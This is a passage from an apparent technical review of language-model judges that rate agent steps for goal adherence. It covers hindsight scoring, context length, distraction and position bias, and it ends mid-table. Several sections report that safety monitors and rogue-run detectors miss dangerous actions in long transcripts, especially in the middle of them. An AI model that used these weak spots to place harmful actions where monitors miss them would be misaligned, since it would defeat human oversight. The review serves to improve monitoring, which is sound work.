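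A judge that can see how a run ended can easily rate the ending instead of the action. Liu and colleagues tested this on 462 runs containing both actions that completed a subgoal and actions that changed nothing, such as looking around the same room twice. With the whole run visible, JEV answered one of two questions about each action.

| Type of action | "Did the action help?" | "Will the task succeed?" |
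|---|---|---|
| Completed a subgoal | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Changed nothing | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The gaps of 0.36 and 0.05 mentioned earlier come from these scores. All six judges in the study separated the two types of action better when asked whether the action had helped.

The judges still made many errors. If a run had four actions that completed a subgoal, a perfect judge would rate those four highest. The best judge by this measure, Decider v1.2, left 36.5% of such actions outside the top places. None of the six judges put even half of the useless actions at the bottom.

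The experimenters also checked which ratings were most useful in practice, by training agents with them. The training method has an agent attempt each task eight times and rewards the attempts that turned out better than the others. Normally, every action in an attempt gets about the same credit. Here, the credit also depended on the judge's rating:

credit = outcome credit + 0.5 × (s − s̄)

where s is the rating of the action and s̄ is the average rating over all the attempts at that task. An action with an above-average rating therefore got extra credit, even in an attempt that failed. If the ratings identify useful actions, the trained agent should do better. The table gives the success rates of a small agent, with 1.5 billion parameters, after training.

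| Ratings used in training | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps so far, "Will the task succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Steps so far, "Did the action help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run, "Will the task succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run, "Did the action help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Showing the judge the later steps improved results by between 4 and 5 percentage points in both settings when the judge was asked whether the action had helped. When it was asked whether the task would succeed, the later steps hurt results on the household tasks enough that the trained agent did worse than without any ratings, and they made almost no difference on the shopping tasks.

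The figures without ratings come from an earlier paper, and each of the others is an average over three evaluations of a trained agent, so repeating the training might change the smaller gaps. But unlike the rank shift, this result is evidence about whether hindsight improves the ratings, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the correct rating.

The results are fairly encouraging for live supervision too. Ratings based only on the steps so far led to much better agents than no ratings did, although the judge made mistakes like the one with the mug. Liu and colleagues still recommend scoring actions after the run ends rather than using the scores to block actions during it.

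They also suggest that a judge could delay its scores or revise them as new steps arrive. In the mug example, the rating for opening the microwave rises from 0.18 to 0.66 one step later, when the judge can see the agent heat the mug. The rating for taking the mug out of the cabinet improves more slowly and never gets above 0.50. Even with a short delay, the score would come too late to prevent an action that can't be undone, such as a payment.

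### What earlier steps add

To keep the two effects apart, write A(p, q) for a judge's accuracy when it sees p earlier steps and q later ones. The value of the earlier steps to a live supervisor is

A(all, 0) − A(0, 0)

while the value of hindsight is

A(all, all) − A(all, 0)

The mug experiment tests only the effect of hindsight, because JEV always saw the earlier steps. Sun and colleagues removed the text from every step, including the most recent ones, which a sliding window would have kept, so the 7.2 points they measured correspond to neither of these differences.

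Evidence about the earlier steps is limited. In *StepShield*, showing the judge all the preceding steps barely improved its recall. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), more history helped some judges and hurt others.

Earlier steps can show that an action is redundant. At the start of the mug run, the agent looks around the room twice in a row. Given the steps so far, JEV rated the first look 0.47 and the second 0.25. The two commands are identical, so a judge that saw only the goal and the command would have no basis for rating them differently. A window of two steps would be enough here, but the earlier step that explains an action may be much further back.

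The best controlled comparison of different amounts of earlier context used human raters. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, hired 78 crowd workers to rate replies in conversations about film recommendations. They picked replies from 40 conversations, each with 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words. Three workers rated each reply in each condition, after reading none, part or all of the earlier conversation.

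The workers rated relevance, or whether the recommended film matched the user's request, as yes or no, and usefulness on a three-point scale. Those rating usefulness also saw the user's next message, so they had a little hindsight in every condition.

Workers who didn't see the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. According to the paper, this was because they had no evidence against the reply and gave it the benefit of the doubt. If a user asks for a comedy and a later reply recommends a thriller, the reply looks fine to someone who never saw the request.

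The study then tested shorter substitutes for the full conversation. Along with the current exchange, some workers saw a summary by GPT-4, others saw GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted, and others saw the user's first request for a film, copied word for word. The table gives agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

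| What the raters saw | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Current exchange only | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Current exchange and GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Current exchange and GPT-4 statement of the user's wish | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Current exchange and the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily with more context, but agreement on usefulness was lower with the whole conversation than with either of the other two amounts of context, because the earlier messages sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, a reply might recommend a film that had already come up, which seems useless, but the user would then say they were going to watch it.

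The labels also changed with context. Relevance labels given without context matched those given with full context for 61% of the replies, and usefulness labels matched for 15%. If raters had picked evenly among the three usefulness labels at random, about a third would have matched, so the context seems to have shifted the ratings systematically. But 15% of 40 replies is only six, and some of the difference may come from different people doing the rating.

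The first request, a single message, led to higher agreement than the entire conversation. This may be the most relevant result for adherence ratings, because the request plays the same part as the goal g, which an adherence judge always has in its prompt. So even with a short window, the judge already has much of what the human raters gained from history. This could be one reason *StepShield* found so little benefit from earlier steps.

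A judge can rate adherence from the original goal, without the earlier history, only if the goal stays the same. The users in these conversations mostly kept to one preference throughout. If a user tells an agent at step 15 not to spend more than $500, that instruction appears only in the history, and a judge that doesn't see it can't correctly rate a purchase at step 40.

Other parts of the study apply less easily to a model judging agent runs. Reading a long record tires people, and Siro and colleagues were partly looking for ways to reduce that effort. A model doesn't get tired, though it can have trouble with long inputs for other reasons. The conversations were also only around 150 words long, while many agent runs have tens of thousands of tokens. And because the study had no ratings from the original users, it measured whether raters agreed with each other, but raters who all lack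 the same piece of information can agree on a wrong rating.

The shift towards favourable ratings is not a general rule for model judges either. In the mug experiment, seeing less made the ratings harsher on average, because the missing steps would have shown why the agent went to the microwave. In the film conversations, the missing messages would often have shown that the reply was a poor match. A judge that sees less of the run can be too lenient or too strict, depending on what the missing part would have shown.

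## Does a judge become less accurate as the history grows?

Judges usually do worse on long runs than on short ones, but the extra history may not be the cause. Long runs may be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to how much the judge reads, in which case cutting the history would not help. If the history is the cause, the model may handle any long input badly, or the earlier steps may include material that misleads it.

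### Finding the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, an early dataset for testing judges on long agent logs. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and people designed the other, a general-purpose team of five agents called Magentic-One. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

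GPT-4o then looked for the decisive error in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge read the whole log and named a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge received the log one step at a time, decided whether the newest step was a mistake, and stopped at the first one it found.
- **Binary search:** the judge decided which half of the log contained the error, received only that half, and repeated this until one step was left.

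The step-by-step method did best, but it named the right step in only 14.2% of cases on average. That average combines 126 runs by the automatically assembled teams, which have at most ten steps, with 58 runs by Magentic-One, which average 52 steps and reach 130, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The table averages the results of two tests, and the judge knew the correct answer to the agents' question in only one of them.

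| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Compared with random guessing, the step-by-step judge did better on the long runs, where it was right almost twice as often as chance, than on the short ones, where it barely beat chance. Its accuracy was much lower on the long runs, but a random guess is also less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from. The numbers are small, since 7.9% of 58 runs is four or five runs. Adherence ratings don't get harder to guess as the run grows, because the judge uses the same scale at step 100 as at step 5.

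Zhang and colleagues also sorted the Magentic-One runs into five levels by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. Accuracy declined with length, and all three methods were close to 0% at the longest level, where a random guess would score about 1%. The levels average fewer than a dozen runs each, and even a judge that was right 5% of the time would more likely than not get all of a dozen runs wrong.

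The step-by-step method has another handicap on long runs, because a single false alarm ends the search. Suppose that a judge recognizes 90% of decisive errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the steps before them, independently at each step. If the error is at step t, the judge's chance of naming it is

0.9 × 0.95^(t−1)

which is 73% for an error at step 5 and 7% for an error at step 50. This judge is equally good at every step, but its score drops to a tenth. The effect may be part of the reason why the step-by-step method declined more steeply than the other two.

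The judges also had to name the agent responsible for the failure, and they became less accurate at this as the Magentic-One runs grew longer, even though they always chose among the same five agents. Judges therefore do seem to be less accurate on longer runs in this dataset, but we can't tell from this study whether the cause is the amount of text or the kind of run.

### Longer runs come from harder tasks

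*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, found that every agent took more steps on harder tasks. Each agent's failed runs were also 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when the researchers compared runs on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, failed runs were shorter, so task difficulty had produced the original difference.

The same could be true of judges. In the 1,000 runs of *AgentProcessBench* (2026), harder tasks took more steps, and failed runs contained a higher proportion of incorrect steps. A long run therefore probably involves a harder task and a less orderly record, and a shorter excerpt from it would still be hard to judge.

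The reference labels may also be less accurate for long runs. The experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They left out most of one set of Magentic-One runs because the long logs were too complex to annotate. If the experts made more mistakes on the longest logs they kept, even a perfect judge would appear less accurate on those logs.

A later dataset, Who&When Pro, weakens the link between length and difficulty. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. So the position of the error is known, and the agent was able to do every task. Still, a successful run of 60 steps probably comes from a harder task than one of six steps.

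*StepShield* almost completely removes the link by choosing each run's length at random, between 3 and 20 steps, and having a language model write a run of that length. The judge saw the current step and five earlier ones, so its input could not keep growing with the run. Its timeliness, the share of detected rogue runs in which its first alert came at the first harmful step or within the next three, still fell as runs got longer. It was 0.71 for runs of 3–8 steps, 0.59 for 9–14 and 0.47 for 15–20.

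False alarms probably explain the decline. An alert before the first harmful step counts as a failure, and the number of harmless steps before it rises from about two in the shortest group to about eight in the longest, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. A detector that only matched fixed text patterns also fell from 0.34 to 0.18, even though long inputs don't make pattern matching less reliable. A decline over run length is therefore weak evidence that a judge struggles with long histories, even if the runs are equally difficult.

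The more useful comparison in *StepShield* varies how many earlier steps of the same runs the judge sees. Timeliness was 0.59 with five earlier steps and 0.55 with all of them. *StepShield* concludes that irrelevant early steps diluted the signal, but with only about 390 detected runs in each condition, the 0.04 gap could easily be chance. The runs are also so short that "all earlier steps" is often not much more than five.

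### Adding screenshots around the decisive one

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of distraction from the effect of length by having a judge assess the same runs repeatedly with different padding. The judge had to decide whether agents operating computers and phones had completed their tasks. Of 278 runs with human labels, the researchers kept the 123 whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot, and they included that screenshot in every assessment.

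They then added either other screenshots from the same run, in order, or noise images that had no readable content but took up the same number of tokens. The judge, CUAJudge running on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL, read all the images in one pass.

The paper reports the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded) with recall R (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted):

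F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 fell from 68 to 61 as Wan and colleagues added real screenshots. When they added noise images instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The two inputs were equally long, so the difference must come from what the images showed. They conclude that competing content, rather than length, causes the decline for this judge. They suggest that F1 may have risen with noise images because the extra uninformative tokens gave the model more room for computation.

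The judge also became more lenient. Precision fell from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly. With these figures, the formula gives a recall of roughly 87% at the start and 95% at the end. For every 100 runs that had succeeded, the judge would have accepted about 68 failed runs at first and about 116 with the most padding.

If adherence judges react in the same way, they will rate late steps too generously, and a drifting agent's adherence will appear to decline less than it does. This is plausible because most screenshots of a failed run show the agent doing sensible things, and these may outweigh the one that shows what it missed. But the experiment didn't test why the judge became more lenient.

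The result seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that accuracy barely changed between one and sixteen screenshots. However, the extra screenshots in that study could contain evidence the judge would otherwise have lacked, which may have made up for any distraction. Wan and colleagues' judge always had the evidence it needed, so more screenshots could do little except distract it. Their judge was also a small model.

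Often no single screenshot is enough to show that an agent has drifted from its goal. If a judge can detect the drift only by comparing many steps, removing those steps would make the judge less accurate.

### Harm from length alone

Two studies of language models in general, rather than judges, blame length itself. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Chroma works on retrieval, which means finding the relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, so it has a commercial interest in the question.)

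In the main test, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They changed only the amount of text around the sentence. All the models got worse as the text grew, and did so faster when the sentence was less similar to the question. In another test, the models answered questions about a user's old conversations with an assistant. They did better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full 113,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chat history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

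Both tests used real prose as the extra text, so they don't separate the effect of length from that of distraction. Other Chroma results show that content matters at a fixed length. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the researchers added sentences about advice from a professor, or about the worst advice from a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text made the task easier for all 18 models.

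This is a problem for judges that see the full history, because an agent's log is coherent and contains many passages that resemble the relevant one. In the invented trading run, every quarter has the same layout of prices, purchases and reasons. To check what the agent bought in quarter 12, a judge has to pick out the right list from 39 similar ones.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler into short problems, between the information and the question. To check that the models could still find the information, they separately asked them to copy it word for word. With 30,000 tokens in the input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

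They then made the filler less distracting by replacing the essays with blank spaces. For the two open models, whose inner workings they could change, they also masked the filler so that the model couldn't read it. The only remaining difference was the distance between the information and the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
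|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Programming | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

The small open models became much less accurate as the history grew, while GPT-4o and Gemini lost little accuracy and sometimes none. The study also tested a Claude model, but the results published for that model are identical for two different tasks, which looks like a misprint.

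An adherence judge's prompt often has the same layout as these problems, with the goal at the top, the action at the bottom and a growing history in between. Repeating the goal after the history would be a simple precaution. When Du and colleagues put the spaces first and the information right before the question, Llama's accuracy fell by at most 20%, compared with 48% on the addition task when the spaces separated the information from the question. Accuracy still fell without that separation, so distance isn't the whole explanation.

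### Do the results conflict?

Wan and colleagues found no harm from noise images, but Du and colleagues found harm from blank spaces. The amount of padding doesn't seem to explain the difference. CUAJudge's largest requests used about 80,000 tokens for 52 images, or roughly 1,500 per image, so eight noise images would add about 12,000 tokens. Llama lost 11 points on the addition task with only 3,750 tokens of masked filler.

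The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. The screenshot judge had to recognize one detail and answer yes or no. The text models had to combine several facts or write a working program, where a single slip makes the whole answer wrong. Rating a step for adherence can resemble either kind of task. Deciding whether one purchase suits a low-emission goal is close to recognizing a detail. Working out how much of the portfolio still suits the goal after 40 quarters of trading is closer to the addition task, so a long history is more likely to make the judge less accurate.

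The two studies also agree that distracting content adds to the harm done by length. Du and colleagues found that essays generally reduced accuracy more than spaces did. On the addition task, Llama's accuracy dropped by 59% with about 7,000 tokens of essays in the input, and by 48% with 30,000 tokens of spaces. So length can do harm by itself, at least in small models.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem from that copy alone. This raised Mistral's accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents. A judge could likewise quote the earlier steps that bear on an action and then rate the action from those quotes. This works only if the judge picks the right steps, which is harder when the evidence is scattered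 over a run than when it is in one block of text.

### Newer judges

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the best judges have improved a great deal. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a test in which a judge reads a long text and a question and chooses the better of two answers. With less than 1,000 tokens of text, most of the four open judges in the paper did well, and one scored almost 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, and at 128,000 tokens one scored 0% on a reasoning task.

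Random guessing would score 50%, so guessing alone can't explain these judges' scores. Tang and colleagues found that when the input was long, judges often ignored the required answer format or gave an explanation that contradicted their choice. Some of the decline may therefore come from failures to answer properly, which a developer can detect and fix more easily than a wrong judgment.

On the same benchmark a year later, GPT-5.6 scored about 81% at every length, according to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). The small judge Kev-4B matched the larger models at 4,000 tokens, with 78.0%, but dropped about 20 points at 8,000. At 64,000 it scored 44.4%, but this is based on only nine answers, four of which were right.

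JEV, the judge that scored the heated-mug run, is also less accurate on long inputs. In *General Decision Models* (2026), its accuracy on questions about long texts fell from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. The questions differed at each length, so difficulty may explain part of the drop, but all three models also declined on tests with set lengths. The household runs that JEV rated were short, so this weakness probably had little effect on those ratings, but it could matter a lot in a run with long tool outputs.

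*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that some safety monitors that are almost perfect on short agent runs do little better than chance on long ones, while others stay accurate, and that a monitor's results on short runs don't predict which will happen. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* reports that even the leading models of 2026 miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts of coding agents.

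GPT-5.6's steady score is consistent with this, because judges in Long-RewardBench are given a question and two answers that indicate what to look for in the text. A monitor searching a transcript for anything dangerous has no such guidance. An adherence judge is somewhere in between, because it is told which step to rate but not which earlier steps matter. A developer who wants to use a judge with full history should therefore test that judge at the lengths it will read.

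### One sentence at a time

Tests of translation judges can separate the effect of how much a judge reads from the effect of how much it has to report. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models mark errors in translations in three language pairs. The judges received the same material in three sizes: segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average, including the original text), whole documents (507 tokens) and groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

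All three judges marked fewer errors in total when they received the same translations in larger portions. The total should have stayed the same, because dividing the translations differently doesn't change the errors in them. GPT-4o and the smaller Claude model also became worse at ranking translation systems in the order that human experts did. Harder material can't be the cause, since the text was identical.

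The judge seems to stop early when it assesses a long document, perhaps because a complete list of errors would be much longer than the replies a model usually gives. One of the Claude models wrote about 300 tokens when it assessed a whole document, but about 1,000 in total when it assessed the same document in segments. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens.

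They tried several remedies. Showing the judge five worked examples of about the right length barely helped. Giving it the full original and translation but asking it to mark the errors in only one sentence, then repeating this for every sentence, made the number of marked errors much more stable, especially for GPT-4o. On whole documents, the marked errors also matched those of human experts better. Training GPT-4o on examples of all three sizes worked too.

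The judge still received the whole document when it assessed a single sentence, so the main problem was the number of verdicts it had to give in one answer, not the amount of text it had to read. For adherence ratings, this supports asking about one step per request, with the history visible, instead of asking for all the ratings at once. A judge that labels 200 steps in one answer may miss late or minor departures because it has so much to write.

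Who&When also suggests that a judge becomes less accurate when it sees more history. On the long runs, GPT-4o found the decisive error in 7.9% of cases when it considered one step at a time and in 4.4% when it read the whole log and named a step. But the step-by-step method also hid the later steps, so the gap could come from hiding those steps, from considering one step at a time, or from both.

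The translation study is weak evidence about very long histories, though, because its largest inputs had 2,713 tokens, less than a single step of the invented trading run. Asking separate questions may keep a judge from cutting its answer short, but the judge could still lose track of what happened in 120,000 tokens of purchases.

They also cost more. For the trading run, they would use about 20 times as many input tokens as a single request for all 40 ratings. Prompt caching reduces the difference, because the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it. It works well for adherence ratings if the question comes after the history, because each step's history begins with the previous step's history.

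Domhan and Zhu point out that a judge assessing a translation sentence by sentence is never asked about a sentence the translator left out. Similarly, a judge that rates an agent's actions one at a time has nothing to rate when the agent fails to do something it should, such as sell the stocks that conflict with its goal. To catch these failures, the judge must also be asked what the agent should have done by now, and it must see enough of the history to answer.

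## Does a judge overlook the middle of a long run?

A judge's accuracy can depend on where the evidence appears in its input as well as on the input's length. Researchers first measured the effect of position in question answering, where models often did worst when the answer was in the middle of the input.

### Moving the answer through the input

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. The researchers moved the answer passage to different positions and checked whether the model's reply contained a correct answer.

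The table shows accuracy with 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens). The last column shows accuracy without any passages, when the model had to rely on what it learned in training.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
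| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, leaving it slightly lower than with no passages at all. Claude-1.3's score differed by only 4 points between the best and worst positions, and LongChat's score barely recovered when the answer was at the end. So even in 2023, the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

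In a simpler test, the models had to look up a random code in a list of up to 300 pairs of codes. When the code to look up came after the list, one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got 45.6% right with the matching pair at the worst position in the list. It got 100% right when the code came both before and after the list. Such models process text from left to right, so they process the list without access to a code that comes only afterwards. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference.

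An adherence judge's prompt usually puts the history before the action to be rated. Repeating the action at the start might help the judge find a specific earlier step, such as the purchase of a particular stock. But each request would then begin differently, which would eliminate most of the savings from prompt caching.

### Why the ends have an advantage

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's representation with a weighted average of information from tokens in the text. A rule called the causal mask limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it.

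This rule favours early tokens. Take an input of three tokens and suppose that each one gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. After one layer, each of the three tokens contributes a third of the last token's representation. In the second layer, the last token averages three representations again, but the first token now makes up all of the first, half of the second and a third of the third. Its share is therefore

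(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%

and it keeps growing with each layer.

| Network | First token's share | Middle token's share | Last token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Three layers, each token keeps half of its old representation | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens in general, with unequal weights too. For a network that consists only of attention layers and whose weights stay within fixed bounds, they showed that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers t grows. The share of the token at position j is at most

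C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The content of the text doesn't matter to this result.

Position encodings, which tell the model the order of the tokens, usually pull the other way by reducing the weight of distant tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed one type that multiplies the weight of a token x places back by about e^(−mx), where m sets the strength of the effect. Over t layers, they found that the two forces balance at a distance of

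x* = t / (e^m − 1)

where a token has the most influence. More layers move this point towards the start of the text, and a larger m moves it towards the end. With 24 layers and m = 0.1, it is about 228 tokens back. These two forces alone give a single peak, though, and not an advantage at both ends.

The explanation so far omits the residual connection, which adds a token's existing representation to the output of each attention layer. The model predicts the next word from the last position, so this preserves the influence of the final tokens. In the last row of the table, which includes a residual connection, the middle token has the smallest share. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance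 between their calculated and measured profiles of token influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

The role of training is less clear. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found the U shape in an untrained 24-layer network, and removing the network's position encoding barely changed the shape. But when Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, accuracy had a U shape only if the training data favoured the first and last positions.

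These results are compatible, because Chowdhury measured how strongly each token affects the network's final state, while Wu and colleagues measured correct answers. A model can learn to find a token whose influence is weak at first. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training on long texts in which the answer could be anywhere made a 7-billion-parameter model much less prone to missing information in the middle. The theory therefore explains why a judge might overlook the middle, but each judge must be tested to find out whether it does.

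### Current models

The effect has almost disappeared in the largest models when the task is to find a single fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model they tested. Most models still did slightly better when the fact was near the beginning or end, but gaps of two or three points could be partly chance. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

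The models in those comparisons answered without extended reasoning. Letting two DeepSeek models reason first made their accuracy vary less across positions. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped one of these models, and found that it often helped by resolving conflicts between documents or picking out the most relevant one.

However, this test was easier than the original, and less like an agent's log, because the researchers chose the other documents at random rather than for their similarity to the question. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this similarity matters a great deal. They placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a long text or in the middle, and surrounded it with other problems (with or without worked solutions) or with unrelated prose. The table shows how four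 recent models did on 50 problems per condition.

| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |

All of these models except GLM-5.1 reasoned before answering, but reasoning didn't prevent the loss of accuracy when the surrounding problems were unsolved. Five older models lost almost no accuracy when the problem was in the middle of 8,000 tokens of unrelated prose. When the older models got a problem in the middle of other problems wrong, their answer matched the solution to one of those other problems 76% of the time, compared with 22% for wrong answers to a problem at the end.

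So the models were often solving the wrong problem. This is partly a failure to identify which problem to solve, rather than a failure to find a fact, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the two. A judge that rates one step is less prone to this confusion because its prompt identifies the step, but it could still mix up the earlier steps.

Evidence about combining several facts is scarcer and mixed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) for the finding that the U shape persists when a question requires several documents. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether a reasoning model would recognize a harmful request from fragments scattered through 16,000 tokens, and the model's responses varied little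 with the fragments' position. Neither result covers judgments that depend on dozens of steps, as judging slow drift might.

In *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and often did better with text in the middle than at the start. This is another reason to repeat the goal after the history.

### Early errors in agents' runs

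Few studies have varied the position of an error in an agent's log. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* found that models used as classifiers missed dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts, and most often when the action was in the middle.

Judges of ordinary runs also miss errors near the start, but probably for a different reason. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected runs by agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They divided each run into segments that each had a single purpose, such as checking a source, and experts marked every segment that introduced or relied on a harmful mistake. Four judges then read 1,000 of these runs, one at a time, and listed the faulty segments. The judges identified the first faulty segment in only 10% to 16% of runs.

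In one run, the agent had to find a snooker match that met a long list of conditions. It settled on the wrong match in the first segment, before checking most of the conditions, and gathered support for that choice in the third. In the seventh, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most of the simpler judging methods flagged only the seventh segment, where the contradiction was obvious.

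The judges were not good at spotting a mistake in the first segment, as they should have been if position were the main problem. The runs were also short, averaging around 12 segments and between about 6,000 and 14,000 input tokens, depending on the judge. A better explanation is that the early choice looked like a reasonable guess and became a clear mistake only when the agent treated it as settled. The same is true of gradual goal drift, where the first departures are the least conspicuous.

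Wang, Feng and colleagues had a judge first list the agent's claims, then check the evidence for each claim and trace which later segments rely on it. The judge then found the first error more often, in 20% to 24% of runs. An adherence judge could similarly keep a list of the agent's commitments and check each one against the goal.

These runs can't show how much position matters, because agents do different kinds of work at different points. Experts marked as faulty 61% of the segments in which an agent made a decision, 52% of those in which it wrote its final answer, and only 3% of those in which it searched for information. A judge that simply distrusted the end of every run would look good at finding late errors. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would have to insert the same fault at different points in otherwise identical runs.

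### Rating the last step or the whole run

When a judge rates a step from its prefix, the action is always at the end of the history, where models tend to do best. The judge may still overlook earlier steps that it needs to understand the action. In the trading run, it can rate a purchase from the goal and the purchase itself, so position should matter little. But if the agent ought to sell a stock it bought at step 20, a judge rating step 40 has to find that purchase about 60,000 tokens from either end of the history.

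The relative position of evidence also changes during the run, because something that happened at step j is j/t of the way through the history at step t. If a user sets a spending limit at step 15, the limit is near the end of the history when the judge rates step 16, halfway through at step 30, and in the first sixth at step 100. A judge that overlooked the middle might apply the limit at first, miss it around step 30, and apply it again later. If the agent broke the limit throughout, its adherence ratings would be too high around step 30. For a single clear instruction, Li and colleagues' results suggest that this effect would be small in the best current models.

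*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against concluding that the middle is the right part to cut, because a judge that finds the spending limit only some of the time still does better than one that never sees it.

When a judge rates every step in one pass, as in *OSWorld-Pro*, most of the steps it rates are in the middle of the run. Suppose it catches 90% of violations near the start and end of a run but only 60% in the middle, and flags 2% of good steps throughout. The formula for the measured violation rate then gives the following results for two invented agents.

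| Agent | Rate | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | True | 20% | 20% | 20% |
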